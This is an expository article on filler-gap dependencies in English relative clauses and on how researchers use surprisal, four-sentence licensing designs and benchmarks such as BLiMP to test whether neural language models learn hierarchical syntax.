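# Filler-gap dependencies in relative clauses as a test of hierarchical syntax in neural language models

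## What are relative clauses, fillers and gaps?

A filler-gap dependency is a link between a phrase in a sentence and a later position where a phrase is missing. In "the person that they sold the land to", no noun follows "to", yet English speakers understand that the person received the land. Linguists have studied these links since the 1960s, partly because the two ends can be very far apart and partly because the rules for them depend on the sentence's structure. Researchers also use them to test whether language models, the computer programs that predict the next word of a text, track sentence structure or only word order.

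### The parts of a relative clause

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, pair the example above with "The person thinks that they sold the land to". The two strings differ by one word but have quite different structures.

A relative clause modifies a noun and contains a gap linked to that noun. In "the person that they sold the land to moved away", the relative clause is "that they sold the land to", and "moved away" belongs to the larger sentence. By itself, "they sold the land to" would be an odd sentence, because "to" has no object. The noun "person" is the filler, a phrase that the listener interprets at a later position where the speaker pronounces nothing. That silent position is the gap, which linguists write as a blank, as in "the person that they sold the land to __". In "the person thinks that they sold the land to", however, "thinks" is the main verb and the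 words from "that" onwards express what the person thinks. No filler supplies an object for "to", so the sentence has to continue with a noun phrase such as "the farmer".

The blank that marks a gap is only notation. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, left it out of the sentences they gave their models, as other experimenters do. A model receives only the words, and nothing in them marks where a phrase is missing.

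A verb or a preposition usually shows that a phrase is missing. Verbs differ in the number and kinds of phrases they combine with, which linguists call the verb's argument structure. A transitive verb requires an object, so "The truck hadn't astounded" sounds unfinished, while an intransitive verb takes none, so "The truck hadn't fallen" is complete. Argument structure also covers the roles these phrases play. "Sell" combines with a thing sold and, after "to", a recipient, whereas the noun after "walk to" names a destination. With many verbs the object is optional. "The lion ate" is a complete clause, so a missing object after "ate" is weak evidence of a gap, whereas "the lion devoured" is incomplete. Wilcox and his co-authors therefore placed their gaps only where they judged a phrase to be obligatory.

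A filler and its gap also depend on each other. *Unbounded dependencies* (Borsley and Crysmann, 2024) shows this with the question "What did you put __ on the table?" Removing "what" and its accompanying "did" gives the ill-formed "\*You put __ on the table?" (an asterisk marks a string that speakers reject). Filling the gap instead gives "\*What did you put it on the table?", which is just as bad. Linguists say that a filler licenses a gap, meaning that it makes the gap acceptable.

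### Where gaps occur

A gap can occur in several positions within a relative clause, and other English constructions also have gaps. The examples below all involve the same sale of land.

| Construction | Example | Filler |
|---|---|---|
| Subject relative | the person that __ sold the land | person |
| Object relative | the land that they sold __ to the farmer | land |
| Prepositional-object relative | the person that they sold the land to __ | person |
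| Relative without "that" | the person they sold the land to __ | person |
| Embedded question | I know who they sold the land to __ | who |
| Main-clause question | Who did they sell the land to __? | who |
| Cleft | It was the farmer that they sold the land to __ | the farmer |
| Topicalization | The farmer, they sold the land to __ | the farmer |

English speakers can drop "that" when the gap is an object, leaving no word to mark where the relative clause begins, but they generally can't drop it when the gap is a subject. *Wh- movement*, a chapter of a University of Pennsylvania syntax textbook, gives "\*the people __ moved in next door" as a typical ungrammatical example. The pattern does occur in older texts and some dialects. Belfast speakers, for instance, accept "There's a shortcut takes you to the shops."

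An embedded question is a question inside a larger sentence. Its filler is a word such as "who" or "what", often called a wh-word, at the front of the question. In an example from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), "who" is the object of "liked", so the verb can be followed by a full stop but not by the pronoun "her". A cleft singles out one phrase by putting it after "it was". Topicalization moves a phrase to the front of the sentence, as in "Beer, I like".

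The filler is less clear in a relative clause with "that" than in one with "who" or "which", where the wh-word is an obvious candidate. The Pennsylvania chapter assumes a silent wh-word at the front of the "that" clause. Borsley and Crysmann prefer to say that such a clause may have no filler, only a link between the gap and the modified noun, although they note that some linguists class "that" as a pronoun and therefore a filler. Research on language models mostly ignores this dispute. *Learning filler-gap dependencies with neural language models* (Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues, 2025) links the gap directly to the noun that the clause modifies, as in "That's the topic that you wrote your first paper on __", and Jian and Manning also call the noun the filler. The choice hardly affects what a model should predict after "on", since the object is missing there under all these analyses.

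### Nesting, and two kinds of rule

The words of a sentence form groups, and the groups sit inside larger groups. Kroeger (2012), in *Filler–gap dependencies and relativization*, brackets a simple case, to which a blank is added here for the gap:

[The woman [that I love __]] is moving to Argentina.

Each bracketed group is a constituent, a string of words that behaves as a unit. One sign of this is that "she" can replace the whole outer group, as in "She is moving to Argentina". The inner group, the relative clause, is nested in the outer one, a noun phrase. The words "love is" are adjacent but do not form a constituent. The verb "is" agrees with "woman", four words back.

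A linear rule depends only on the order and distance of words, while a hierarchical rule depends on constituents and how they nest. Many sentences fit both. An English learner could turn "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?" by fronting either the first auxiliary verb (a linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (a hierarchical rule). A relative clause in the subject can make the two rules produce different questions. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) gives the example "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", from which the linear rule produces "\*Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

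English speakers follow the hierarchical rule. This rule is not trivial to learn because, as *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) points out, sentences normally reach us as sequences of words, with no brackets to mark their structure. Noam Chomsky took speakers' choice of this rule as evidence that humans have an inborn preference for hierarchical syntax. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) traces this argument to his writings of 1965 and 1980.

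### Position, distance and islands

For fillers and gaps, a linear rule might say that once a wh-word has appeared, some later noun phrase may go missing. That rule is too generous. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019) contrasts these two sentences, shortened here and with brackets added:

- [The policeman [who the criminal shot __]] shocked the jury.
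- \*[The policeman [who the criminal shot the politician]] shocked __.

In both sentences, "who" comes before the gap, but in the unacceptable one the relative clause ends before the gap. A filler must be "above" its gap in the structure, which means that the gap must be inside the smallest constituent that contains the filler and other material. For "who", that constituent is the relative clause, which includes the position after "shot" but not the one after "shocked".

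Linguists call this relation c-command and define it on a tree diagram, in which each constituent is a node that dominates the nodes of everything inside it. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?*, say that one node c-commands another if neither directly dominates the other and every node that dominates the first also dominates the second. They treat this as an approximation, because the exact condition on fillers and gaps is more complicated.

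If that condition is met, a speaker can add any number of clauses between the filler and the gap, as in "I know who the gardener said the butler believed you insulted __". In the same paper, Wilcox and colleagues use test sentences with up to four added clauses. People find such sentences hard, but linguists attribute the difficulty to memory and think there is no grammatical limit. Each added clause is nested inside the one before it, so the filler stays above the gap in the sentence's structure no matter how many words separate them.

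This freedom has exceptions. In 1967 the linguist John Ross described parts of a sentence that normally cannot contain the gap for a filler outside them, and he named them islands. The islands that *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists include complex noun phrases, clauses that begin with a wh-word, and adjunct clauses, which are optional additions such as "while the robbers slept". Length does not explain this restriction. The Pennsylvania chapter compares "Which celebrity did he mention that he had run into __?" with "\*Which celebrity did he mention the fact that he had run into __?" The second adds only "the fact", which makes the clause part of a complex noun phrase.

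Relative clauses are islands too. A gap inside one can link to the noun that the clause modifies, but not to a filler further out: "\*the revolutionary who I dislike the journalist who interviewed __". Islands also vary between languages. Kobzeva and colleagues report that Norwegian, unlike English, allows a gap inside an embedded "whether" question. Linguists disagree about whether islands come from rules of grammar, how people process sentences, or how they organise information in discourse.

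### Why linguists group these constructions together

Relative clauses and questions can be grouped together because both link a filler to a gap. In both, a phrase is missing at the gap, any number of clauses can come between the filler and the gap, and the same islands block the link. The two constructions still differ in function and form. For example, English speakers ask "What did Kim say __?" but do not say "\*the thing what Kim said __".

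Schools of linguistics describe that link differently. In the movement account, which the University of Pennsylvania chapter follows, the filler starts out in the position of the gap and moves to the front of a clause. For example, in "They wonder which wildebeest the lions will devour", the phrase "which wildebeest" begins as the object of "devour". Relative clauses show the full range of island effects found in questions, which the chapter takes as evidence that both are formed by the same kind of movement.

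Head-driven phrase structure grammar, the framework that Borsley and Crysmann survey, uses features instead of movement to link fillers and gaps. A verb that lacks its object carries a feature marking that a noun phrase is missing. Each larger constituent inherits the feature from the one inside it, until a matching filler joins the structure and cancels it. This approach goes back to Gerald Gazdar's work in 1981. In this account, questions and relative clauses are largely alike at the bottom and in the middle of the dependency, but differ at the top, where the filler, if there is one, appears.

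Linguists disagree about what a construction is. Sag, in *Explaining Constructional Diversity*, quotes Chomsky's 1993 view that relative clauses and similar constructions are "taxonomic artifacts", by-products of more general principles. Sag's own tradition keeps constructions in the grammar and arranges them in a hierarchy of types, so that a type can share some properties with related types and have others of its own. Still, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, say that linguistic theories largely agree that these constructions share many properties, while noting that each also has quirks that might lead a learner to treat it separately.

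### Language models and surprisal

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far. For example, after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a good model gives "blue" or "clear" a far higher probability than "refrigerator" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *N-gram Language Models*). Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole sentence. In practice, many models predict tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Three types of model appear repeatedly in research on gaps.

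An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from how often that word followed the previous n − 1 words in a collection of text. A 5-gram model therefore uses only the last four words.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that processes text one word at a time and updates an internal memory at each step. Learned gates control what the memory keeps and discards, so information from an early word can last through a long sentence.

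A transformer builds a representation of each token in a series of layers, using a mechanism called attention to draw in information from other tokens in the context. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models.

To compare predictions, researchers convert probabilities into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

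S(wᵢ) = −log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In Jurafsky and Martin's three-sentence example, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham", the word "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do". A 2-gram model trained on these sentences therefore gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I" (about 0.58 bits of surprisal) and "do" a probability of 1/3 (about 1.58 bits).

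Surprisal also correlates with how hard a word is for people to process. High surprisal does not necessarily mean that a word is ungrammatical, because a grammatical word can be rare or implausible in its context.

After "The person that they sold the land to", a model that has linked "person" to the gap should give a fairly high probability to a verb such as "moved" and a low probability to "the". After "The person thinks that they sold the land to", these probabilities should reverse. A 5-gram model cannot distinguish the two cases, because it predicts the next word from only the last four, "sold the land to", which are the same in both.

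## Why would a gap reveal knowledge of structure?

Unlike a 5-gram model, an LSTM or a transformer has access to the words that distinguish the two sentences about selling land, but it could use them in several ways, only some of which involve sentence structure. Researchers test models on gaps because gaps are hard to predict from shallow cues. Such cues may still be enough in some cases, depending largely on which sentences the experimenter compares.

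### Predicting an absence

Wilcox and colleagues (2018) singled out gaps as a new kind of test because a network has to generalise about missing material to learn the dependency. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, say that a learner has to recognise the sentence's hierarchical structure and notice a position where nothing is pronounced.

The words just before a gap usually favor the wrong continuation. After "spoke with", most English sentences continue with a noun phrase such as "the teacher", but in "The person that the boys spoke with __ left", a verb follows. To predict that verb, a model has to give more weight to the beginning of the sentence than to "spoke with".

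An experimenter can break the dependency by removing the filler or by filling the gap:

- \*The person thinks that the boys spoke with __.
- \*The person that the boys spoke with the teacher left.

A model that has learned the dependency should assign a higher probability to a gap after a filler than without one, and a lower probability to a noun phrase in the gap's place.

These two effects are not equally good evidence. A filler needs a gap somewhere, but not at any particular point, so "the teacher" is not yet a mistake when it appears. The sentence could still become "The person that the boys spoke with the teacher about __ left". *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2022) makes the same point about embedded questions and concludes that a model could have learned the right rule and still show no extra surprise at a filled position. If the extra surprise occurs,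 it suggests that the model predicted a gap there. People similarly read more slowly at a noun phrase where an earlier filler had led them to expect a gap.

Rote memory is a less likely explanation when the filler and the gap are far apart. In about 100,000 parsed sentences from CHILDES, a database of child language, the same paper counts 396 sentences with two layers of embedded clauses, 44 with three and only 9 with four. Some of these sentences may not contain a gap. Most language models train on far more text than this, but a model that links a filler to a gap across four or five clauses has probably had few examples to copy.

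### How agreement tests differ

The earlier standard test was subject-verb agreement. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", in which the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". They call "cabinet" an attractor because it differs in number from the subject and may cause an agreement error. A model that followed the linear rule "agree with the most recent noun" would choose "is".

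Most sentences are too easy to expose such a rule. Linzen and colleagues trained a small LSTM specifically to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and it was wrong in 0.83% of cases. Even versions that received only the nouns of each sentence were wrong in only 4.2% to 4.5% of cases. With four attractors before the verb, however, the full model's error rate was 17.6%, while the noun-only versions' rose to as much as 84%. An LSTM trained as an ordinary language model did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and the researchers concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn agreement.

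Later work overturned that conclusion. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained larger LSTMs only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, in four languages. A model may choose the right verb form from meaning alone, as in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", where "bark" fits dogs better than neighbourhoods. To remove this cue, the researchers replaced the content words of each test sentence with random words of the same grammatical form, which produced strings such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The LSTMs' accuracy fell from 92.1% to 85.5% in Italian and from 81.0% to 74.1% in English, although the English test had only 41 original sentences. On the English nonsense sentences, a 5-gram model reached 43.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

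Agreement and gap tests measure different things, even in the same sentence. After "The boys that the girl spoke with", an agreement test compares the probabilities of "are" and "is". Both are verbs, so a model can pass without predicting that a verb comes next. A gap test compares a verb with a noun phrase such as "the teacher". To pass it, the model must predict that no object follows "with".

A model's ability to handle agreement is still connected to its ability to handle gaps. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) points out that a verb inside a relative clause agrees with that clause's own subject, while a verb outside agrees with the main subject. A model that misplaces the clause boundary will often choose the wrong verb form. But agreement holds between parts of a single clause, whereas a gap can be several clauses below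 its filler. For this reason, Boguraev and colleagues use agreement as a control condition in their study of gaps. Linzen and colleagues had suggested that the restrictions on unbounded dependencies might need richer syntactic representations than agreement does.

Gap tests also have limits. They depend on the model's knowledge of which verbs and prepositions need an object, so the nonsense-word control is hard to use with them. Gulordava and colleagues note that their random substitutions ignore argument structure, as in "stays the shuttle", and a gap test with the wrong verb no longer tests anything. Passing a gap test also doesn't show that the model has understood the sentence. Wilcox and colleagues treat the dependency purely as a matter of licensing, and a model could predict that something is missing after "with" without connecting it to "person".

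### Rules that could produce the right answer

Passing the test is evidence of hierarchical structure only to the extent that simpler rules would have failed it. Ordinary text is mostly consistent with both kinds of rule, so a learner need not choose between them. For English question formation, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* cites an estimate that sentences distinguishing the linear rule from the hierarchical one make up less than 0.1% of speech to children (its own count gives 0.22%). It also describes early n-gram learners that seemed to succeed on questions but did not generalise to other sentence types.

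The same suspicion applies to gaps. Replying to positive results from LSTMs, Chaves (2020), in *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, conjectured that the models had more probably picked up surface regularities than abstract generalisations. "Surface regularities" could mean several things, so it helps to compare some specific rules:

- Adjacent-word statistics: the last few words determine the prediction.
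- A noun-plus-"that" rule: once "that" has directly followed a noun, a noun phrase will be missing after some later verb or preposition.
- A template for one construction: the sequence noun, "that", noun phrase, verb, preposition ends in a gap.
- A hierarchical rule: a filler licenses one gap, which must be inside the clause that modifies or follows it.

Now take these two sentences:

- The person that the boys spoke with __ left.
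- \*The person that helped the boys spoke with __.

In the starred sentence, the filler "person" is already understood as the subject of "helped". The relative clause ends at "boys", and "spoke" is the main verb, so "with" needs its own object, as in "The person that helped the boys spoke with the teacher".

Both sentences have the same four words before the blank, "the boys spoke with", so a 5-gram model must make the same prediction for both. That prediction is presumably a noun phrase, which is wrong for the acceptable sentence. The noun-plus-"that" rule predicts a gap in both and is wrong about the starred one. The hierarchical rule gets both right. So does the template, because in the starred sentence "that" comes before a verb instead of a noun phrase. Distance helps a model little here, since five words separate "person" from the blank in one sentence and six in the other.

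The starred sentence breaks two conditions, because "person" already has a gap and the new gap is outside the relative clause. To test only whether a filler is limited to one gap, an experimenter could use "\*The person that __ spoke with __ left", where both gaps are inside the clause. Wilcox and colleagues built this kind of test from embedded questions, such as "\*I know what __ devoured __ at sunrise".

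Other sentence beginnings can distinguish between the remaining rules. The beginnings in the table all end in "the boys spoke with", and each cell shows what a rule predicts next.

| Beginning | Adjacent words | Noun plus "that" | Template | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person that the boys spoke with | noun phrase | gap | gap | gap |
| The person that helped the boys spoke with | noun phrase | gap | noun phrase | noun phrase |
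| The person thinks that the boys spoke with | noun phrase | noun phrase | noun phrase | noun phrase |
| The person that the teacher said the boys spoke with | noun phrase | gap | noun phrase | gap |
| The person the boys spoke with | noun phrase | noun phrase | noun phrase | gap |
| I know who the boys spoke with | noun phrase | noun phrase | noun phrase | gap |
| The fact that the boys spoke with | noun phrase | gap | gap | noun phrase |

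The hierarchical rule gives the correct answer in every row, provided that the model has also learned what kind of clause follows "fact". An experimenter can detect reliance on the template by adding a clause ("the teacher said"), dropping "that", or changing the noun to "fact". A model with enough templates could still get every row right, but it would need a new template for each extra clause, so this explanation becomes less plausible as more clauses separate the filler from the gap.

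A rule can be hierarchical and still apply only to relative clauses. If a model handled "The person that the teacher said the boys spoke with" but failed on "I know who the boys spoke with", its rule would be narrow but could still be hierarchical. Whether models have one representation for all gap constructions is therefore a separate question, and Desai and Nair describe the behavioural evidence as mixed. Tests of islands examine the exceptions to the rule, which are structures where a gap is not allowed.

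*Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* compares a gap inside an embedded question with one that comes after the question has ended. The gap after the question is forbidden, but it is also further from the filler, so a model that merely lost track of distant fillers would appear to follow the hierarchical rule. To control for distance, the experiment includes a second set of sentences in which the gap is far from the filler but allowed.

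### What is special about relative clauses

Many of these experiments use embedded questions because the sentences are easy to match. "I know what the lion devoured" and "I know that the lion devoured" differ by one word. Wilcox and colleagues preferred embedded questions to main-clause questions such as "What did the lion devour?", which also add "did" and change the form of the verb.

Tests that use "what" and "who" have a drawback, because these words signal that a gap is coming. The 2022 paper acknowledges that a simple linear rule, which predicts a gap at a likely position after any filler, would do well on its basic tests. Relative clauses with "that" have no wh-word. The filler in "the person that the boys spoke with" is an ordinary noun, "person", which fills no gap in most sentences.

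"That" is an unreliable replacement for the wh-word. It can point something out ("that person"), introduce what someone thinks ("thinks that they left"), or follow a noun without introducing a relative clause. Tighidet and Ballier (2022), in *Fine-tuning a Subtle Parsing Distinction Using a Probabilistic Decision Tree*, contrast "the man that I saw", which has a gap, with "the fact that I saw a man", which has none. Some strings allow both readings, such as "the suggestion that he was advancing", which can mean a suggestion he was putting forward, with a gap after "advancing", or the idea that he was moving forward.

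Even so, a model that always predicted a gap after a noun and "that" would often be right. In the collection of parsed English that Tighidet and Ballier examined, relative clauses were at least 15 times as common as clauses of the "fact that" type. This ratio overstates the rule's success because it includes relative clauses with "which" or no marker. They also retrained a statistical tagger, a program that labels each word's grammatical category, to distinguish the two uses of "that". On a test set with 194 uses of the "fact that" type, the version with the most training data labeled only four correctly, partly because many training examples kept an older label that did not make the distinction.

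When a speaker drops "that", as in "The person the boys spoke with left", a listener has to infer from two noun phrases in a row that a clause has begun. In the 2016 agreement experiments, Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict verb number. On sentences with one attractor, its error rate was 3.2% when no relative clause came between subject and verb, 9.9% when there was a relative clause with a marker such as "that", and 25% when there was one without a marker. The network seems to have relied heavily on small grammatical words to find clause boundaries.

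The filler also has two roles. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* explains that a reader interprets the head noun once in the main clause and once at the gap. In "The books my cousin likes __ were interesting", "books" is the object of "likes" and the subject of "were". A model that has used "books" as the missing object still needs it as the subject of the next verb. In an embedded question such as "I know what my cousin likes __", the filler has no second role, and the sentence can end at the gap.

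### Building a minimal pair

A minimal pair should differ only in the property under test, which is difficult to achieve with relative clauses. When "that" marks the clause, there is no wh-word to swap for it, and removing "that" leaves the gap in place. So an experimenter has to change another part of the sentence, and that change may itself affect the model's predictions.

Jian and Manning, who study the order in which a model learns patterns, add the verb "thinks", as in the earlier pair about selling land. They took subjects, verbs and objects from Wikipedia sentences and put them into fixed frames, using only verbs that allow a person after the preposition. Both versions keep "the person", "that" and an embedded clause, so they are well matched.

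Very early in training, the extra word "thinks" caused a difference between the model's predictions for the two frames that looked like knowledge of relative clauses. When Jian and Manning repeated the measurement with nine different verbs instead of "thinks" alone, including "believes", "says" and "reports", the early difference disappeared. Varying the verb does not remove every shortcut. The noun-plus-"that" rule would still distinguish the frames, because "that" follows a noun in one and a verb in the other.

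Boguraev and colleagues compare two sentence openings of the same length, "The boy who the man liked", which should continue with "was", and "The boy and the man liked", which can continue with "him". Only one word differs, but with "and", the boy becomes one of two people doing the liking, and there is no embedded clause. "Who" also brings back the wh-word that makes embedded questions easier. Even a 5-gram model could distinguish these short versions, since the last four words are "who the man liked" in one and "and the man liked" in the other. Their longer versions avoid this problem by putting an extra clause between the filler and the gap.

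*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* uses the same swap but varies the vocabulary more widely, as in "The customer who the lady sounded like" and "The customer and the lady sounded like". Its constructions use several filler words and several possible continuations, so that a mechanism tied to "who" alone is not mistaken for a general one. The continuations in this example are a full stop and "me". The full stop is an odd choice for a relative clause, because "The customer who the lady sounded like" still lacks a main verb.

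Changing the noun instead, as in "The person that the boys spoke with" and "The fact that the boys spoke with", would preserve the length, the word "that" and the embedded clause, and the noun-plus-"that" rule would fail to distinguish the two. But the nouns differ in meaning and in the words they usually appear with, and a model could learn separately that "fact that" comes before a complete clause. "The person that helped the boys spoke with" keeps the noun, and the same rule fails on it, but it adds a verb and arranges the clauses differently.

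## How is sensitivity to a gap measured, and what can distort the result?

The minimal pairs described so far all change something besides the gap. Most experimenters therefore compare four sentences instead of two and check whether a filler shifts a model's predictions in the right direction. The result depends on where in the sentence they measure, which verbs they use and what they count as success.

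### The four-sentence design

Wilcox and colleagues varied whether their 2018 test sentences had a filler and whether the object position was filled or empty.

| | Filled position | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | \*I know that the lion devoured __ at sunrise. |
| Filler | \*I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | I know what the lion devoured __ at sunrise. |

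The acceptable sentences are on one diagonal of the table and the unacceptable ones on the other. A filler should therefore raise surprisal in the "filled" column and lower it in the "gap" column. The licensing interaction combines the two effects:

Interaction = [S(filler, filled) − S(no filler, filled)] − [S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap)]

If a model has learned the dependency, the first bracket is positive and the second is negative, so subtracting the second adds its size to the total. An interaction of zero means the filler does not affect the choice between a gap and a filled position. The 5-gram model that Wilcox and colleagues used as a baseline scored exactly zero.

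Each bracket compares the same words after two different openings. If "gazelle" is a rare word, it adds roughly the same surprisal with and without a filler, so most of that surprisal cancels out. It would not cancel out in a direct comparison of "devoured a gazelle" with "devoured at".

The formula also works without a wh-word, since the frames from the earlier sections can fill the same four cells. "The person that they sold the land to" has a filler, "The person thinks that they sold the land to" has none, and either can continue with "moved" or "the farmer". These two openings differ more than "what" and "that" do, so less of the unwanted variation cancels.

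### Where to take the measurement

Wilcox and colleagues measured surprisal both locally, at the words just after the object position ("at sunrise"), and as a sum over everything from the gap to the end of the embedded clause.

A gap without a filler can be measured just after the gap because the error is local. Once "at" follows "devoured", the object is missing and no later word can supply it. A filler without a gap becomes an error only at the full stop, so a model might show small increases in surprisal at several words, and only a sum would capture them all. In practice, the interaction peaked just after the gap and was close to zero in the rest of the sentence.

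The local measurement had a flaw. In the filled sentences, "a gazelle" comes before the measured words, "at sunrise", so a model that predicted a gap would already have shown higher surprisal before the measurement began. Later studies, including *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, measure surprisal at the filled object itself. The words then differ between the two columns of the table but stay the same within each column, so the interaction remains valid.

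### A shift or an outright preference

A positive interaction shows that a filler shifts a model's predictions towards a gap, but the model may still give a higher probability to a word that fills the gap than to one that leaves it open. Lan, Chemla and Katzir's *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* therefore also uses an absolute criterion. For example, after "I know who you talked with", "yesterday" must have a lower surprisal than "Mary".

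The two criteria use the same surprisals. Let D be the number of bits by which a model favors the gap:

D = S(filled) − S(gap)

The absolute criterion requires D to be above zero when there is a filler. The licensing interaction is D with a filler minus D without one. The numbers below are invented to show how the criteria can disagree.

| Surprisal in bits (invented) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
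| Filler, filled | 6 | 9 |
| Filler, gap | 8 | 6 |
| No filler, filled | 3 | 9 |
| No filler, gap | 12 | 6 |
| **Licensing interaction** | 7 | 0 |
| **D with a filler** | −2 | 3 |

Model A passes on the interaction but fails on the absolute criterion. The filler makes the filled continuation 8 times less probable (from 1/8 to 1/64) and the gap 16 times more probable (from 1/4096 to 1/256), so the odds of a gap against a filled position rise by a factor of 128, or 2⁷. But even after a filler, the filled continuation is four times as probable as the gap.

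Model B, by contrast, favors the gap by 3 bits with or without a filler, so it has not used the filler. The absolute criterion is a stricter test of the final prediction, but it cannot replace the interaction.

The two criteria can also give different results for real models. In one of Lan and colleagues' tests, on sentences with two linked gaps, a transformer met the relative criterion in 97.2% of cases but the absolute one in only 35.8%. Lan and colleagues still call the absolute criterion lenient because it accepts a preference of any size, and they think a good learner should find the grammatical continuation much more probable.

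Because the absolute criterion compares different words, a model can fail it for reasons unrelated to gaps. Lan and colleagues suggest that a model might wrongly choose "annoy you" over "annoy soon" because "you" is so frequent. Many different words can follow a gap, and each receives only part of the gap's total probability, so the result can depend on which of them the experimenter picks. They also note that a model could pass the interaction criterion by making "soon" more likely and "you" less likely anywhere after "who", regardless of structure. Either criterion can rule out a linear rule only if the test sentences include cases where that rule would fail.

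### Revising the 2018 metric

The interaction is the sum of two effects, so it can be positive even when one of them is absent. Suppose that a filler lowers the surprisal of a gap from 12 bits to 5 but leaves the surprisal of a filled position at 3 bits. The interaction is again 7 bits, but the model has learned only that a gap requires a filler, and not the reverse.

In 2022, Ozaki, Yurovsky and Levin, in *How well do LSTM language models learn filler-gap dependencies?*, reanalysed data from the first of the 2018 experiments with this problem in mind. The data came from two LSTMs, a large one from Google and the smaller Wikipedia model of Gulordava and colleagues, and covered gaps in subject, object and prepositional-object position. Ozaki and colleagues proposed two criteria:

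- **Flip:** a filler must raise surprisal when the position is filled and lower it when there is a gap.
- **Divide:** the grammatical sentences must have lower surprisal than the ungrammatical ones.

They present the second as the more demanding, but they tested it by comparing the average for the two grammatical sentences with the average for the two ungrammatical ones. The difference between those averages is always half the licensing interaction. For model A, the averages are 5.5 and 9 bits, a difference of 3.5. When the second is tested this way, the flip is the stricter requirement because it checks each effect separately.

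They also changed the measurements. For filled sentences, they moved the local measurement to the object itself. They divided the surprisal of the whole clause by its length, since a clause with a gap is shorter. And they added the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which corrects a sentence's probability for its length and for how common its words are:

SLOR = (1/N) × Σ [log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) − log p(wᵢ)]

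Here N is the number of words, and p(wᵢ) is the word's overall frequency.

The local measurement flipped for both LSTMs in all three positions. This supports a stronger conclusion than the 2018 paper could, namely that the networks had learned both halves of the dependency. Each of the other two measures flipped only for the Google model, and only for subject gaps. In the remaining cases, clauses with "that" scored better than clauses with a wh-word whether or not there was a gap.

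Ozaki and colleagues trust the local result more because measuring over more words also picks up more irrelevant differences. That seems right. A missing flip over a whole clause is also weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the dependency, since a filled position isn't an error if the gap comes later.

### Whole-sentence accuracy

Broad benchmarks usually use only two sentences per item. The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*; Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and covers 12 areas of English grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher total probability, so guessing yields 50%. Seven of the sets test fillers and gaps, with pairs such as "Brett knew what many waiters find" and "\*Brett knew that many waiters find."

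| Filler-gap pairs in BLiMP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 60.2% |
| LSTM | 73.9% |
| GPT-2 (an early OpenAI transformer) | 81.3% |
| Individual human raters | 86.9% |

The 5-gram model scored exactly zero on the licensing interaction but beat chance here. One likely reason is that the sentences are short. In the example about waiters, "what" is one of the last four words before the full stop, so even a 5-gram model has access to it.

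Accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of a preference, so a difference of 0.01 bits counts as much as one of 20 bits. And the total surprisal includes the words "what" and "that". If a model assigns "that" a higher probability than "what" after "Brett knew", the unacceptable sentence starts with an advantage unrelated to the gap. The four-sentence design avoids this problem by measuring surprisal only on later words.

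### Verbs, length, templates and frequency

The design assumes that a gap without a filler is unacceptable, which is not true of verbs with optional objects, such as "ate". A filler can hardly improve a gap that was already acceptable, so the interaction shrinks. If the surprisal of the gap without a filler were 7 bits instead of 12 for model A, its interaction would fall from 7 bits to 2, even with the same predictions after a filler. Even when experimenters choose verbs that they judge to need an object, the model's training data may include those verbs without one. A low score can therefore reflect what a model has learned about a verb rather than about fillers.

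Sentence length can distort the result because each additional token lowers a sentence's total probability. BLiMP matches the sentences in each pair by the number of entries from its word list. "Visit" and "drop by" each count as one entry, so paired sentences can still differ in their number of tokens. Warstadt and colleagues report that these length differences are spread more or less randomly across the acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

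Some evaluators divide log-probability by sentence length instead. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models, scores BLiMP by average log-probability per token. This can change which of two sentences scores higher. Suppose one sentence has a surprisal of 30 bits over 6 tokens and another has 36 bits over 8. The first has the higher total probability, but the second scores higher on the average because its surprisal is 4.5 bits per token rather than 5. Warstadt and colleagues tried alternative measures and found that the results did not change drastically, although this was for BLiMP as a whole.

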